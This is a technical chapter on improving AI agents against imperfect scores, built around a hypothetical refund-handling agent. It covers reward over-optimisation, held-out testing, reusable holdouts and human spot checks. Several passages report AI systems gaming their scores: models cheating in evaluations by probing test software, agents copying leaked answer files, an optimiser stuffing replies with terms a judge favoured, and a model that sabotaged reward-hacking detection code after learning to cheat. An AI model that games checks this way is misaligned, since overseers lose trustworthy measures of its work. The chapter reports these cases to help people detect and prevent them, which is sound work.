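Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons in the proxy's training data and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. If the formula held exactly and K were never the limit, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 15%.

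In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for much smaller proxies. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, while a straight line explained 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. The pattern also held when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

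Aouad and colleagues optimised by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model, and they leave training the model and using human preferences to future work. Their formula also relies on the labels matching the target apart from random noise, so more complaints about correct refusals would not justify a larger budget.

A rubric doesn't remove the limit either. In the medical experiment described earlier, the proxy rose while the outside measure fell, as in the 2022 curves.

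Laidlaw and colleagues take a different approach and calculate how much of a proxy gain an engineer can trust. Let r be the correlation between proxy and target in the base policy's behaviour. They prove that:

gain on target ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (gain on proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The formula measures both gains in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the old and new agents reach each situation and take each action there. It grows very quickly when the new agent does things the old one rarely did.

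Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the target has improved by at least (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the target may have got worse. The correlation has to be calculated across individual situations and actions. Meta's 0.95 cannot be used here because it compared whole versions of a chatbot.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising changes in the situations an agent reaches, not just changes in its choice at each step. The difference matters because small changes at each step add up. If the refund agent's chance of handing over rises from 2% to 5% per turn, the share of ten-turn conversations it hands over rises from 18% to 40%. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in simulations and in training a language model. The scores below are for the target, and higher is better, including among negative numbers.

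| | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on each action | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

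Without a penalty, the agents hacked the proxy in every case. In traffic control, where the proxy was average speed, automated cars blocked the on-ramps to keep motorway traffic flowing freely. The new penalty did better than the usual one in all four rows, but the difference for the language model was small. A chatbot that writes one reply has no later situations to reach, so in its case the two penalties differ only in how strongly they penalise unusual text.

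The table also shows each penalty at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by checking results against the target. A team without reference labels could not have chosen the strength this way.

### Which brakes need reference labels

An engineer can apply most limits on optimisation without labels, but needs them to set those limits well.

| Brake | Possible without reference labels | What needs them |
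|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving the old version | Measuring the distance and subtracting the penalty | Choosing its strength |
| Early stopping | Stopping after a fixed number of steps | Finding where the target peaks |
| Ensemble of judges or reward models | Using the lowest or average score | Checking that their errors differ |
| Cap on edits | Allowing only a few changes per round | Knowing how many rounds are safe |
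| Limit on the size of a reward | Cutting off extreme scores | Checking that the cut does not hide serious failures |

Penalties may have much the same effect as early stopping. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping earlier. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. The proxy score can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising after the gold score peaks. Similarly, in majority-vote training, the reward rose while accuracy collapsed.

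The theorem from Laidlaw and colleagues uses the correlation under the base policy. The shop could therefore estimate that correlation using only trusted verdicts on the current agent's ordinary conversations, without examples of hacks the agent has yet to discover. But an estimate from a small sample would be uncertain, and the shop would have to measure the correlation again whenever it adopts a new base version.

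Ensembles help when their members make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation, but according to the title of one paper they cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. This may be because members often share mistakes, as with the nine judges worth about two independent votes. Without labels, an engineer can count disagreements between judges but cannot detect errors that all the judges share.

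A cap on edits, like the one in PROCTOR, makes each change easy to review and undo. It doesn't limit total drift, since fifty rounds of two edits can replace an entire prompt. It also doesn't limit the effect of a single edit. The instruction to hand over disputed refusals would pass such a cap and still change how the agent treats thousands of customers. The shop should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one.

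Capping rewards removes the heavy tail that Kwa and colleagues warn about. A pass-or-fail judge already caps rewards, but this doesn't prevent reward hacking. The arithmetic model that got approval by writing "python" never received more than 1 for an answer, and its accuracy still collapsed. A cap can also discard information about how serious an error is, so that a wrongly paid refund of $2,000 counts the same as one of $5.

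If the shop has no trusted verdicts, its most defensible choice is to search briefly and stay close to a version that has worked. It will probably stop before the peak, and it will not know how much improvement it missed.

### What learned hacks can bring with them

Optimising an imperfect signal too far may cause harm beyond the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in real coding environments where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chats but not reliably in agent tasks.

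Describing the tricks as acceptable in the training instructions prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model used the tricks just as much. What the model associates with a hack therefore seems to matter, as well as the hack itself. This makes the result hard to apply to a refund agent that learns to hand over too many customers, since nothing marks that behaviour as cheating. A loop that edits only the harness also doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot cause this kind of spread through training.

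Security incidents in 2026 made the concern less hypothetical. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both named their reinforcement learning environments as one source of harmful behaviour by their agents. Redwood Research, an outside group OpenAI brought in, described the behaviour it observed as score-seeking rather than a longer-term scheme. In its own assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. It also found that biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time, and suspects that better training environments caused the decrease.

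*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the testing software. According to CyberScoop, more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and when a user challenged the models, they called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time. An engineer therefore can't rely on asking the agent whether it cheated.

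CyberScoop reports that the researchers suspect the cause is how companies train and align the models. A team that replaces the model inside its agent therefore can't assume that a more advanced one will cheat less, and should measure again how the agent gets its score.

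## Testing each change on held-out cases

The shop has to know whether each new version is better than the one it would replace. Success on the failures that prompted a change is poor evidence of this, because the optimiser wrote the change to fix them. For example, an instruction that lists the correct refunds for 40 disputed orders would fix all 40 but help no other customer. The shop therefore needs a *held-out set*, a collection of cases that it hides from the optimiser and uses only to test changes.

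### Separating the cases

The split into training and held-out cases should come before any optimisation, since a case that has already shaped the prompt can't test it fairly. In PROCTOR, the prompt-revision system that Wahi built, the coordinating agent runs the whole suite once, divides it into two parts with the same share of passes and failures, and keeps that division for the rest of the run. The models that diagnose failures and write changes see only training cases. After each round, the coordinating agent reads only the pass rate on the held-out cases, not which ones failed.

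*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) is a Scale AI benchmark that measures how well a model can improve another agent's harness. It uses three parts instead of two.

| Part | What the optimiser sees | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Cases, results and full traces | Finding out why the agent fails |
| Validation | One average score | Choosing between versions |
| Test | Nothing | Measuring the final version |

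The optimiser's working environment doesn't contain the test cases, so keeping them secret doesn't depend on the optimiser obeying an instruction. A loop that runs for months has no final version to test, but the shop could use its test set once a quarter and then replace the cases.

A random split can fail when cases are related. Suppose a courier's breakdown leads 60 customers to write in, and 40 of these conversations go into the training set and 20 into the test set. A rule about that courier would raise both scores but would not help customers the following month. The shop should keep all conversations about one incident, or from one customer, on the same side of the split. Training on older conversations and testing on newer ones does much of this, and it also matches how the agent is used, since it learns from past conversations and handles future ones.

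Related cases also provide less information than the same number of independent cases. The formula used to calculate that nine judges were equivalent to about two votes applies here. If 1,000 test conversations come from 200 customers with five each, and results for the same customer have a correlation of 0.3, the conversations provide as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 455, independent cases.

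The text of a change can reveal memorisation before the change is tested. PROCTOR's auditor looks for stretches of about ten or more words copied from a training case, and for identifiers that occur in only one case. Any example the optimiser adds to the prompt must use invented details and state the principle behind it.

The set also needs maintenance. When the refund policy changes, the shop must relabel or remove the affected cases. A new product line can make the whole set unrepresentative even if every label is still right. When the shop replaces the set, it should run the current version on both the old and the new cases. Otherwise, higher scores on an easier set will look like progress.

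The customer in a stored conversation cannot react to a new reply, so a held-out case has to be either a single decision, such as how to answer one message, or a scenario with a simulated customer, as in CARE's release gate.

### New cases and correct labels

A better score on held-out cases shows that the gain extends beyond the cases the optimiser saw. Whether the gain reflects what the shop wants depends on who or what assigns the score. When Wahi's optimiser filled the agent's explanations with terms that the judge favoured, the pass rate would presumably have risen on held-out cases too, because the same judge would have graded them. To detect such reward hacking, the shop needs reference labels from outside the loop for at least some of its held-out cases.

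Wahi's judge of code quality shows why the source of the labels matters. It matched 80% of the reference scores on its tuning cases but only 51.9% on the full suite, where a model had supplied most of the reference scores. Only human scores for the directories the model scored could have shown whether the judge or the labels were at fault.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the current version passes 80% of cases and a new one really passes only 75%. The number of cases needed to notice the fall is approximately:

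cases per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)) ÷ (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between two equally good versions to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 0.80 and 0.75, the result is 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

| Fall in the pass rate | Cases per version |
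|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,550 |

These figures assume that each version gets its own independent sample, as in a live comparison on different customers. If the shop runs both versions on the same cases, it can ignore those on which they agree and look only at the rest:

cases ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of cases with different results ÷ (p − q)²

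If a small edit changes the result in 10% of cases, mostly for the worse, about 310 cases are enough to detect the five-point fall. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, the versions would disagree on 35% of cases, and the shop would again need about 1,100.

In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) optimised only the part of a prompt that tells an agent when to stop, retry or check its work. They then compared the old and new prompts on 134 held-out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The prompts gave different results on 28 tasks. The new prompt succeeded on 22 of these and the old one on six, a net gain of 16 tasks, or 11.9 percentage points. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.5% of the time.

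When they repeated the optimisation with twice the budget, the split was 21 to 10, a gain of 8.2 points. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. Both runs favour the new instructions, but the size of the gain is uncertain. They had also tested three other parts of the prompt separately, and testing more changes makes a lucky result more likely. Multiplying the first result's 0.5% by four to allow for this gives 2%, which is still fairly strong evidence.

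PROCTOR's best evidence is much weaker. It comes from a suite of 100 cases, 81 for training and 19 held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and by 10.5 on the held-out ones, and Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. But a gain of 10.5 points on 19 cases means that only two more cases passed. One more pass would have been a gain of 5.3 points and three would have been 15.8, so the close match is due in large part to the held-out pass rate moving in steps of about 5.3 points. If only two results changed and each was equally likely to improve or worsen, both would improve a quarter of the time. The gain may be real, since reruns of an unchanged suite usually differed by less, but 19 cases are too few to establish that.

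Wahi's other held-out sets, which Wahi describes as smoke alarms rather than measurements, have only four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases have none. PROCTOR warns of overfitting when the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't. If a change repairs 5% of all cases and breaks none, there is a 74% chance that a held-out set of six cases includes none of the repaired ones, so most such improvements would set off the warning.

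The shop should also decide which groups of customers it wants to protect. One request in five falls outside its refund policy, so a set of 1,000 cases contains about 200 such requests. If a new version's accuracy on those requests dropped from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy would fall by only four points, which could easily look like chance. About 80 cases from the group are enough to detect the 20-point drop within it.

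### How repeated use wears a set out

All these calculations assume that the shop chose the versions without looking at the test results. In a loop, each result influences what the optimiser tries next, so information about the test cases gradually enters the agent, even if no model ever reads a test case.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with an attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. A competitor who knows nothing about the problem submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers. About half score slightly above 50% by luck. The competitor keeps those and combines them by majority vote on each question. The combined list scores well above 50% on the leaderboard's cases but gets only about half of other cases right. An optimiser that keeps whichever edits scored well does something similar, though less efficiently.

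An analyst can also overfit to held-out cases without intending to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and assigned the labels at random, so there was nothing to learn. They used half the examples for training and held out the rest. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in training into a classifier. Its accuracy was more than 63% on the held-out half but 50% on fresh data.

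### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that releases as little as possible about the held-out cases:

1. It calculates the new version's score on the training cases and on the held-out cases.
2. If the two are close, for example within four points, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree.
3. If they are further apart, it returns the held-out score with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
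4. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

Small random changes to the threshold keep the analyst from working out its exact value. In the experiment with random labels, the algorithm prevented the false discovery.

The number of versions the method can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them overfit. The proof requires the held-out cases to be independent draws from the same population as future cases. With the constants in the proof, checking 100 versions to within five points at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten, would take about 55 million cases, far more than the shop has. Dwork and colleagues say these settings are not meant for direct use, and they chose much looser ones for their experiments, which used 10,000 held-out examples.

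Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It announces a new score only if a submission beats the best previous one by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A lucky submission raises the bar, which makes another lucky one less likely, so luck can improve the score only a few times. If k is the number of submissions and n the number of held-out cases, the largest error grows no faster than:

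(log(k × n) ÷ n)^(1/3)

Under the attack with random answers, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of k ÷ n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of cases. With many submissions, this is much faster than the growth of the Ladder's error bound. However, the Ladder assumes independent cases from an unchanging population, and its guarantee is weak at the shop's scale. For 100 versions and 1,000 cases, the proof limits the error only to about 33 points.

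The Ladder does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version whose margin is one standard error of the difference between two submissions on the same cases, and it resisted the attack well. On 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the official one. That competition had shown little overfitting anyway, so the test shows that the Ladder does no harm when submissions are honest. Blum and Hardt suggest that reused test sets often stay reliable because people who check only whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect using the Ladder.

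The shop can adopt the same rule by keeping a change only if the new version beats the current one by a margin, and telling the optimiser only whether it kept the change. With a margin of one standard error, about one useless change in six would still pass on a fresh set, so a margin of two is safer if the shop can accept missing small improvements. All optimisers should share one record of the best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts that receive their own feedback.

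Neither method protects against a wrong label or a change in the refund policy. If the judge overrates long apologies, the scores from both methods will include that error.

### Gains that carry over and gains that do not

Automatic revision can improve performance on unseen cases when the score is reliable. In HarnessOpt-Bench, models rewrote harnesses for four kinds of work, including answering questions about office documents and completing command-line tasks, and each benchmark's own checker scored the results. The best optimiser, Claude Opus 5, closed 19% to 67% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, depending on the task and the coding tool it used.

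However, the scores that the optimisers saw were too favourable. In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the final version's test score was worse than the best validation score seen during the search. Ursekar and colleagues don't attribute this entirely to overfitting, because all runs on a task used the same split of cases and some test sets may have been harder. Either way, the shop shouldn't report the score it used to pick the winner.

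Gains also shrank as the starting harness improved. On the command-line tasks, the average gain was 31% of the possible improvement when the optimiser started from a harness that solved nothing, but only 2% when it started from an established one that solved 38%. That 2% is little more than one percentage point, which a 36-case test would almost certainly miss. On three of the four tasks, every final harness lost part of its gain when Ursekar and colleagues ran it with two other models. The shop should therefore repeat its held-out test whenever it replaces the model inside its agent.

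Learning from failures alone has produced much less. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied three systems that leave the model's weights unchanged and build up a memory, a document of skills or a set of harness instructions. Each model worked through tasks it had already failed three times. A checker selected the failed runs, and the system drew lessons from them without being told the right answer or even that the runs had failed.

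Right after each update, the agents could solve some of the tasks they had just failed. On held-out tasks, which included 134 household tasks and 100 customer-service tasks, they rarely improved for long and sometimes got worse. Extending the household training to 800 tasks didn't help. In this experiment, the agents learned only from real failures, so false alarms can't explain the poor results.

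This happens partly because agents learn the wrong lessons. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the updates by hand and found that many misidentified the cause of the failure, including between 39% and 53% of those in the customer-service tasks, depending on the model and system. Some lessons left out the conditions under which they were true. For example, "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page". One lesson was to hand a customer over after three unsuccessful explanations, even when the agent could still have fixed the problem.

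When Zhao and colleagues removed the wrong lessons and kept only those they had verified, the agents solved slightly more of their old failures in all five combinations of model, system and task that the researchers tested. But in four of the five, the final held-out score was no better than with no lessons, because the correct lessons were too closely tied to the tasks they came from. In the refund shop, "order 4417 was a late cancellation, so deduct $5" is correct but doesn't help with the next order.

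Learning from successful runs improved held-out scores much more than learning from failures, and telling the system how the checker had scored each failure helped only a little. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap, because the successes came from tasks the model could always solve and the failures from tasks it could not. Still, the result suggests that the shop should give its optimiser some conversations that trusted reviewers consider good, as well as the complaints.

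### Whether the same loop would succeed twice

A single successful run of a loop doesn't show that the method works, because an early accident can affect everything that follows. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, tested two memory systems three times each on web-browsing tasks. The agent attempted the tasks one after another and added to its memory after each, so every task was new when the agent reached it. The memory system received the true result after each attempt.

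On 180 tasks involving the software platform GitLab, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with one of the memory systems. Three runs are too few to measure any single spread well, but adding a memory increased the spread in 17 of 24 comparisons.

Part of the reason is that an accidental success can establish a bad habit. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the distance between two places with a formula for points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally right, so the agent saved the method to its memory. The earlier it saved the method, the more often it used it later.

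The order of the tasks mattered even more. The main benchmark usually presents its tasks roughly from easy to hard, and in that order one of the systems scored 1.5 points higher than an agent with no memory, a difference that could be chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the system scored 4.5 points lower than that agent. Giving the memory system more information, such as the scoring criteria and error messages, recovered 31% of the loss.

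Other results on task order are mixed. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), changing the order of five learning episodes changed which of several methods ranked first. But *EASE* (2026) reports success rates between 54.2% and 57.5% for one method across six orders of the same 120 household tasks, a difference of four tasks. The effect of order seems to depend on the method and the tasks, so the shop has to test its own loop.

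The shop's live loop runs only once, with customers in the order they arrive. But the shop can replay the improvement process offline on stored logs several times, in different orders, and test each resulting agent on the same held-out cases. If the results range from a gain of six points to a loss of four, the live version's score may be due to the order in which complaints arrived.

### Leaked answers and impossible cases

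A held-out test only works if the agent can't find the answers. In early runs of Wahi's loops, the agents could read files in a workspace that still contained results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers, and they copied them. On a suite of 47 contract cases, the agent scored 100%. After Wahi removed the old results and the file tools, the same agent scored 68.1%. Scores on five other suites also fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%.

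A faulty reference answer in one of the 47 cases exposed the leak. To pass that case, the agent had to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal breach of the rules. No honest reading of the contract leads to that answer, so an honest agent could pass at most 46 cases.

Restricting the environment prevents this kind of leak, but it can also distort the score. In one of Wahi's tests without file tools, four cases timed out because the prompt still contained an instruction to read a file. All four passed after the optimiser added an instruction at the top of that section of the prompt for the agent to work from the text it had.

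Wahi now plants impossible cases in test suites. The refund shop could add a $33 order with an expected refund of $417.23. An agent that gives that answer has almost certainly seen the label, by whatever route, so the shop should investigate before trusting any of its results. The expected answer must be this specific because if the case only required the agent to pay where the policy says to refuse, an agent could also pass it by making an ordinary mistake.

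An agent that recognises an impossible case could deliberately get it wrong, although Wahi has not seen this happen. An agent that copies only some of the answers may miss the impossible cases by chance. If it copies 30% of the answers at random, one impossible case has a 30% chance of exposing it, and five have an 83% chance. A lenient model judge could cause a false alarm by approving an honest answer to an impossible case, so these cases should be scored by exact comparison. If an impossible case ends up among the training cases, the optimiser will treat it as a failure and may add an absurd rule to fix it.

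An agent can also score well dishonestly without seeing the answers. The optimiser that packed explanations with terms the judge scored highly had no access to the reference answers. Its agent would have failed every impossible case, as an honest agent does, so those cases would not have exposed it.

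## Checking a sample by hand

Anyone who read a handful of those explanations would have noticed that they all began with the same preamble. An employee who reads a conversation brings in information from outside the loop, and can look up the order, apply the refund policy and object to something that no rubric mentions. But according to *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run of an industrial agent system. At ten minutes each, 400 conversations would take about 67 hours, so the shop has to choose carefully which ones to read.

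### Choosing which conversations to read

Human review of a sample is called a *spot check*, and the simplest kind uses a random sample. If a fault affects 1% of conversations, a random sample of *n* misses it with probability 0.99ⁿ, so reviewers need 299 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects one conversation in a thousand, they need 2,995. These figures assume that reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they overlook it half the time, they need 598 conversations for the same chance of finding a 1% fault. Finding one instance among 299 gives only a rough estimate of how common the fault is, since the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2%.

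To estimate how often the agent fails, the shop can do better than a purely random sample. In the earlier table of 100,000 conversations, the agent had failed in 46% of the flagged conversations and 1.1% of the others. The outcome of a flagged conversation is harder to predict, so reviewing one provides more information. For a fixed number of reviews, the most precise estimate comes from reviewing each group at a rate proportional to:

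√(share of bad conversations × share of good conversations)

This is 0.50 for flagged conversations and 0.10 for the rest, so the shop should review flagged conversations at nearly five times the rate of the others. With 400 reviews, it would check about 125 flagged and 275 unflagged conversations, each chosen at random within its group. The shop doesn't know these shares at the start. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends a small random pilot to estimate them and gives every case some chance of review. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) similarly assigns more human ratings to the kinds of cases where a judge predicts those ratings poorly.

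Suppose the employees find 57 failures among the 125 flagged conversations and 3 among the 275 unflagged ones. Dividing 60 by 400 would give a failure rate of 15%, which is far too high because the sample contains so many flagged conversations. The shop has to weight each group by its share of the traffic:

failure rate = 0.0875 × (57 ÷ 125) + 0.9125 × (3 ÷ 275) = 5.0%

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. Even if the employees had found no failures in their sample of it, the signal could still have missed nearly 1,000 failures. For a similar reason, CARE kept some of its inspection capacity for conversations with low suspicion scores.

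### Hiding the verdict and the version

A reviewer who knows that the judge has failed a conversation may keep looking until something seems wrong. The reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* therefore worked without seeing the judge's output. The shop should also mix flagged and unflagged conversations, because a sample of only flagged ones reveals the verdict. If the sample compares two versions of the agent, reviewers shouldn't know which version wrote which reply. They may still be able to tell if one version has an obvious habit, such as ending every message with a cheerful goodbye.

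When runs are too long to read quickly, reviewers can start from a model's verdict. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), the failed runs of search agents averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, and each would take roughly three hours to read. Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed where the errors might be, and a human annotator then checked, corrected or discarded each proposal. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a similar procedure for 1,794 coding runs. Two people reviewed every failed run and agreed closely, but both started from the same draft, so their agreement may partly reflect it.

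In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise each part of a run without saying where the error was. In the refund shop, a program could similarly put the order time, the relevant policy clause and the amount paid next to each conversation, without giving a verdict. Employees would then read faster and still judge for themselves.

### Comparing two reviewers

Having a second reviewer label part of the sample shows how far to trust the first. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a second annotator independently labelled 30% of the runs of three computer-use agents, and a third resolved disagreements. The first two agreed in 89.2% to 98.6% of cases on whether the agent had completed the task.

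Such percentages can be misleading when failures are rare. If two employees each marked a random 5% of conversations as failures, they would still agree on 90.5% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two employees agree on 95% of conversations under these conditions, their kappa is only (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095 = 0.47. The annotators of the computer-use agents reached a much higher kappa of 0.77 to 0.88.

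Disagreements can also reveal a gap in the policy. If two experienced employees disagree about whether the agent should have handed over a customer, the shop has to settle the question before using either verdict as a reference label.

### Deciding in advance what stops a release

People who have already seen a result can usually find a reason to accept it. In the experiment on leaky test suites described earlier, Zhang avoided this by fixing an acceptable loss of 1.5 percentage points before collecting the data. The refund shop could write down two rules before anyone reads a conversation:

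- The release stops if the upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate is above 7%.
- It also stops if reviewers find a single forbidden payment of more than $500.

The second rule is necessary because one very expensive error hardly changes an average.

The shop should also choose the sample size before it starts reviewing. If it checks the interval after every review and stops as soon as the result looks good, the interval is less reliable than stated. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after each of up to 3,000 runs. In 46.5% of the audits, the interval excluded the true value at least once.

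A *confidence sequence* is an interval that stays valid no matter how often someone looks at it. For every possible success rate, the method keeps a running score that starts at 1 and tends to grow when the evidence contradicts that rate. If the rate is correct, its score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the method rules out any rate whose score reaches 20. In the simulation, the sequence contained the true value from start to finish in 99.5% of the audits, but its final interval was wider than the ordinary one.

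Such methods do not need a good judge to be valid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports that a related method remained valid when all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases. It is valid because it chooses the cases for human review at random, and a better judge only reduces the number of reviews needed.

### Correcting the flag rate

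If the shop knows how often its signal errs, it can estimate the failure rate from the flags alone. The *Rogan–Gladen formula*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, subtracts the false-alarm rate *a* and divides by Youden's J:

failure rate = (flag rate − a) ÷ J

In the refund shop, a flag rate of 8.75% corresponds to a failure rate of (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 0.05, or 5%.

In practice, the shop has to estimate the error rates from a limited number of conversations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to model judges and include this uncertainty in the variance:

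variance = (f(1 − f) ÷ N + (1 − t)² × a(1 − a) ÷ G + t² × m(1 − m) ÷ B) ÷ J²

Here *f* is the flag rate among *N* conversations, *t* is the estimated failure rate and *m* is the missed-failure rate. *G* and *B* are the numbers of good and bad conversations with trusted verdicts. The shop's 95% interval would run from 4.8% to 5.2% if it knew both error rates exactly, but from 1.1% to 8.9% if it had estimated them from 200 good and 100 bad conversations.

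The false-alarm rate causes almost all of this widening because it applies to the 95% of conversations that went well. If it were 6% instead of 5%, the estimated failure rate from the same flags would be 3.7%. Raising the missed-failure rate from 20% to 30% would only increase the estimate to 5.8%. The shop therefore needs many more good conversations than bad ones to estimate the error rates efficiently. But reviewing only flagged conversations would find no missed failures, and a purely random sample would need about 2,000 reviews to find 100 failures.

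With so few failures, the correction may not be worth the effort. If the shop counts the failures in 400 random verdicts, its margin of error is about 2.1 points. Using the same verdicts to estimate the error rates and then correct the flag rate raises the margin to about 3.0. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges and found that none beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes on pairs of chatbot replies, while one did on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark. The correction is most attractive when the shop can reuse its estimated error rates for many weeks, but this is only safe if the rates don't change.

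### Combining the judge with human verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a judge's verdicts on all cases and human verdicts on a few of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientific data, such as predicted protein structures. In the refund shop, it works like this:

1. The judge marks all 100,000 conversations and flags 8.75% of them.
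2. Employees review a random 400 of these conversations and find 20 failures. The judge had flagged 16 of the 20, along with 19 good conversations.
3. In the sample, the judge's failure rate was too high by (19 − 4) ÷ 400, or 3.75 percentage points.
4. The shop subtracts this error from the overall flag rate: 8.75% − 3.75% = 5.0%.

The method does not assume that the judge is accurate. It does require a random sample and a judge that nobody has tuned on the same human verdicts. With *n* human verdicts and *N* judged conversations, the 95% interval is:

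estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors ÷ n + variance of the judge's verdicts ÷ N)

This saves human labels when the judge's errors vary less than the true outcomes do. Here they vary more, because the judge is wrong in 5.75% of conversations while the agent fails in only 5%. The margin is 2.3 points, slightly worse than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (2023) describes a version that gives the judge a weight *w*:

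estimate = failure rate in the sample + w × (overall flag rate − flag rate in the sample)

If the sample contains too many flagged conversations, it probably also contains too many failures, so the formula lowers the estimate. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge. The best weight for the shop is about 0.45.

| How the shop uses 400 human verdicts | Approximate 95% margin around 5% |
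|---|---|
| Random sample, Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.0 points |
| Random sample, original prediction-powered inference | ±2.3 points |
| Random sample, human verdicts only | ±2.1 points |
| Random sample, weighted version | ±1.7 points |
| 125 flagged and 275 unflagged conversations | ±1.4 points |

The shop gains most by using the flags to choose which conversations to review. The last margin is also the roughest estimate, because it depends on only about three failures in the unflagged group. A better judge or a higher failure rate can change how the other methods rank. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the conditions under which prediction-powered methods are more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

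### How much a judge can save

With a random sample, no unbiased way of combining the verdicts can save much if the judge is weak. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge multiplies the value of each human verdict by at most:

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge is right no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² is at most 0.5, and using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

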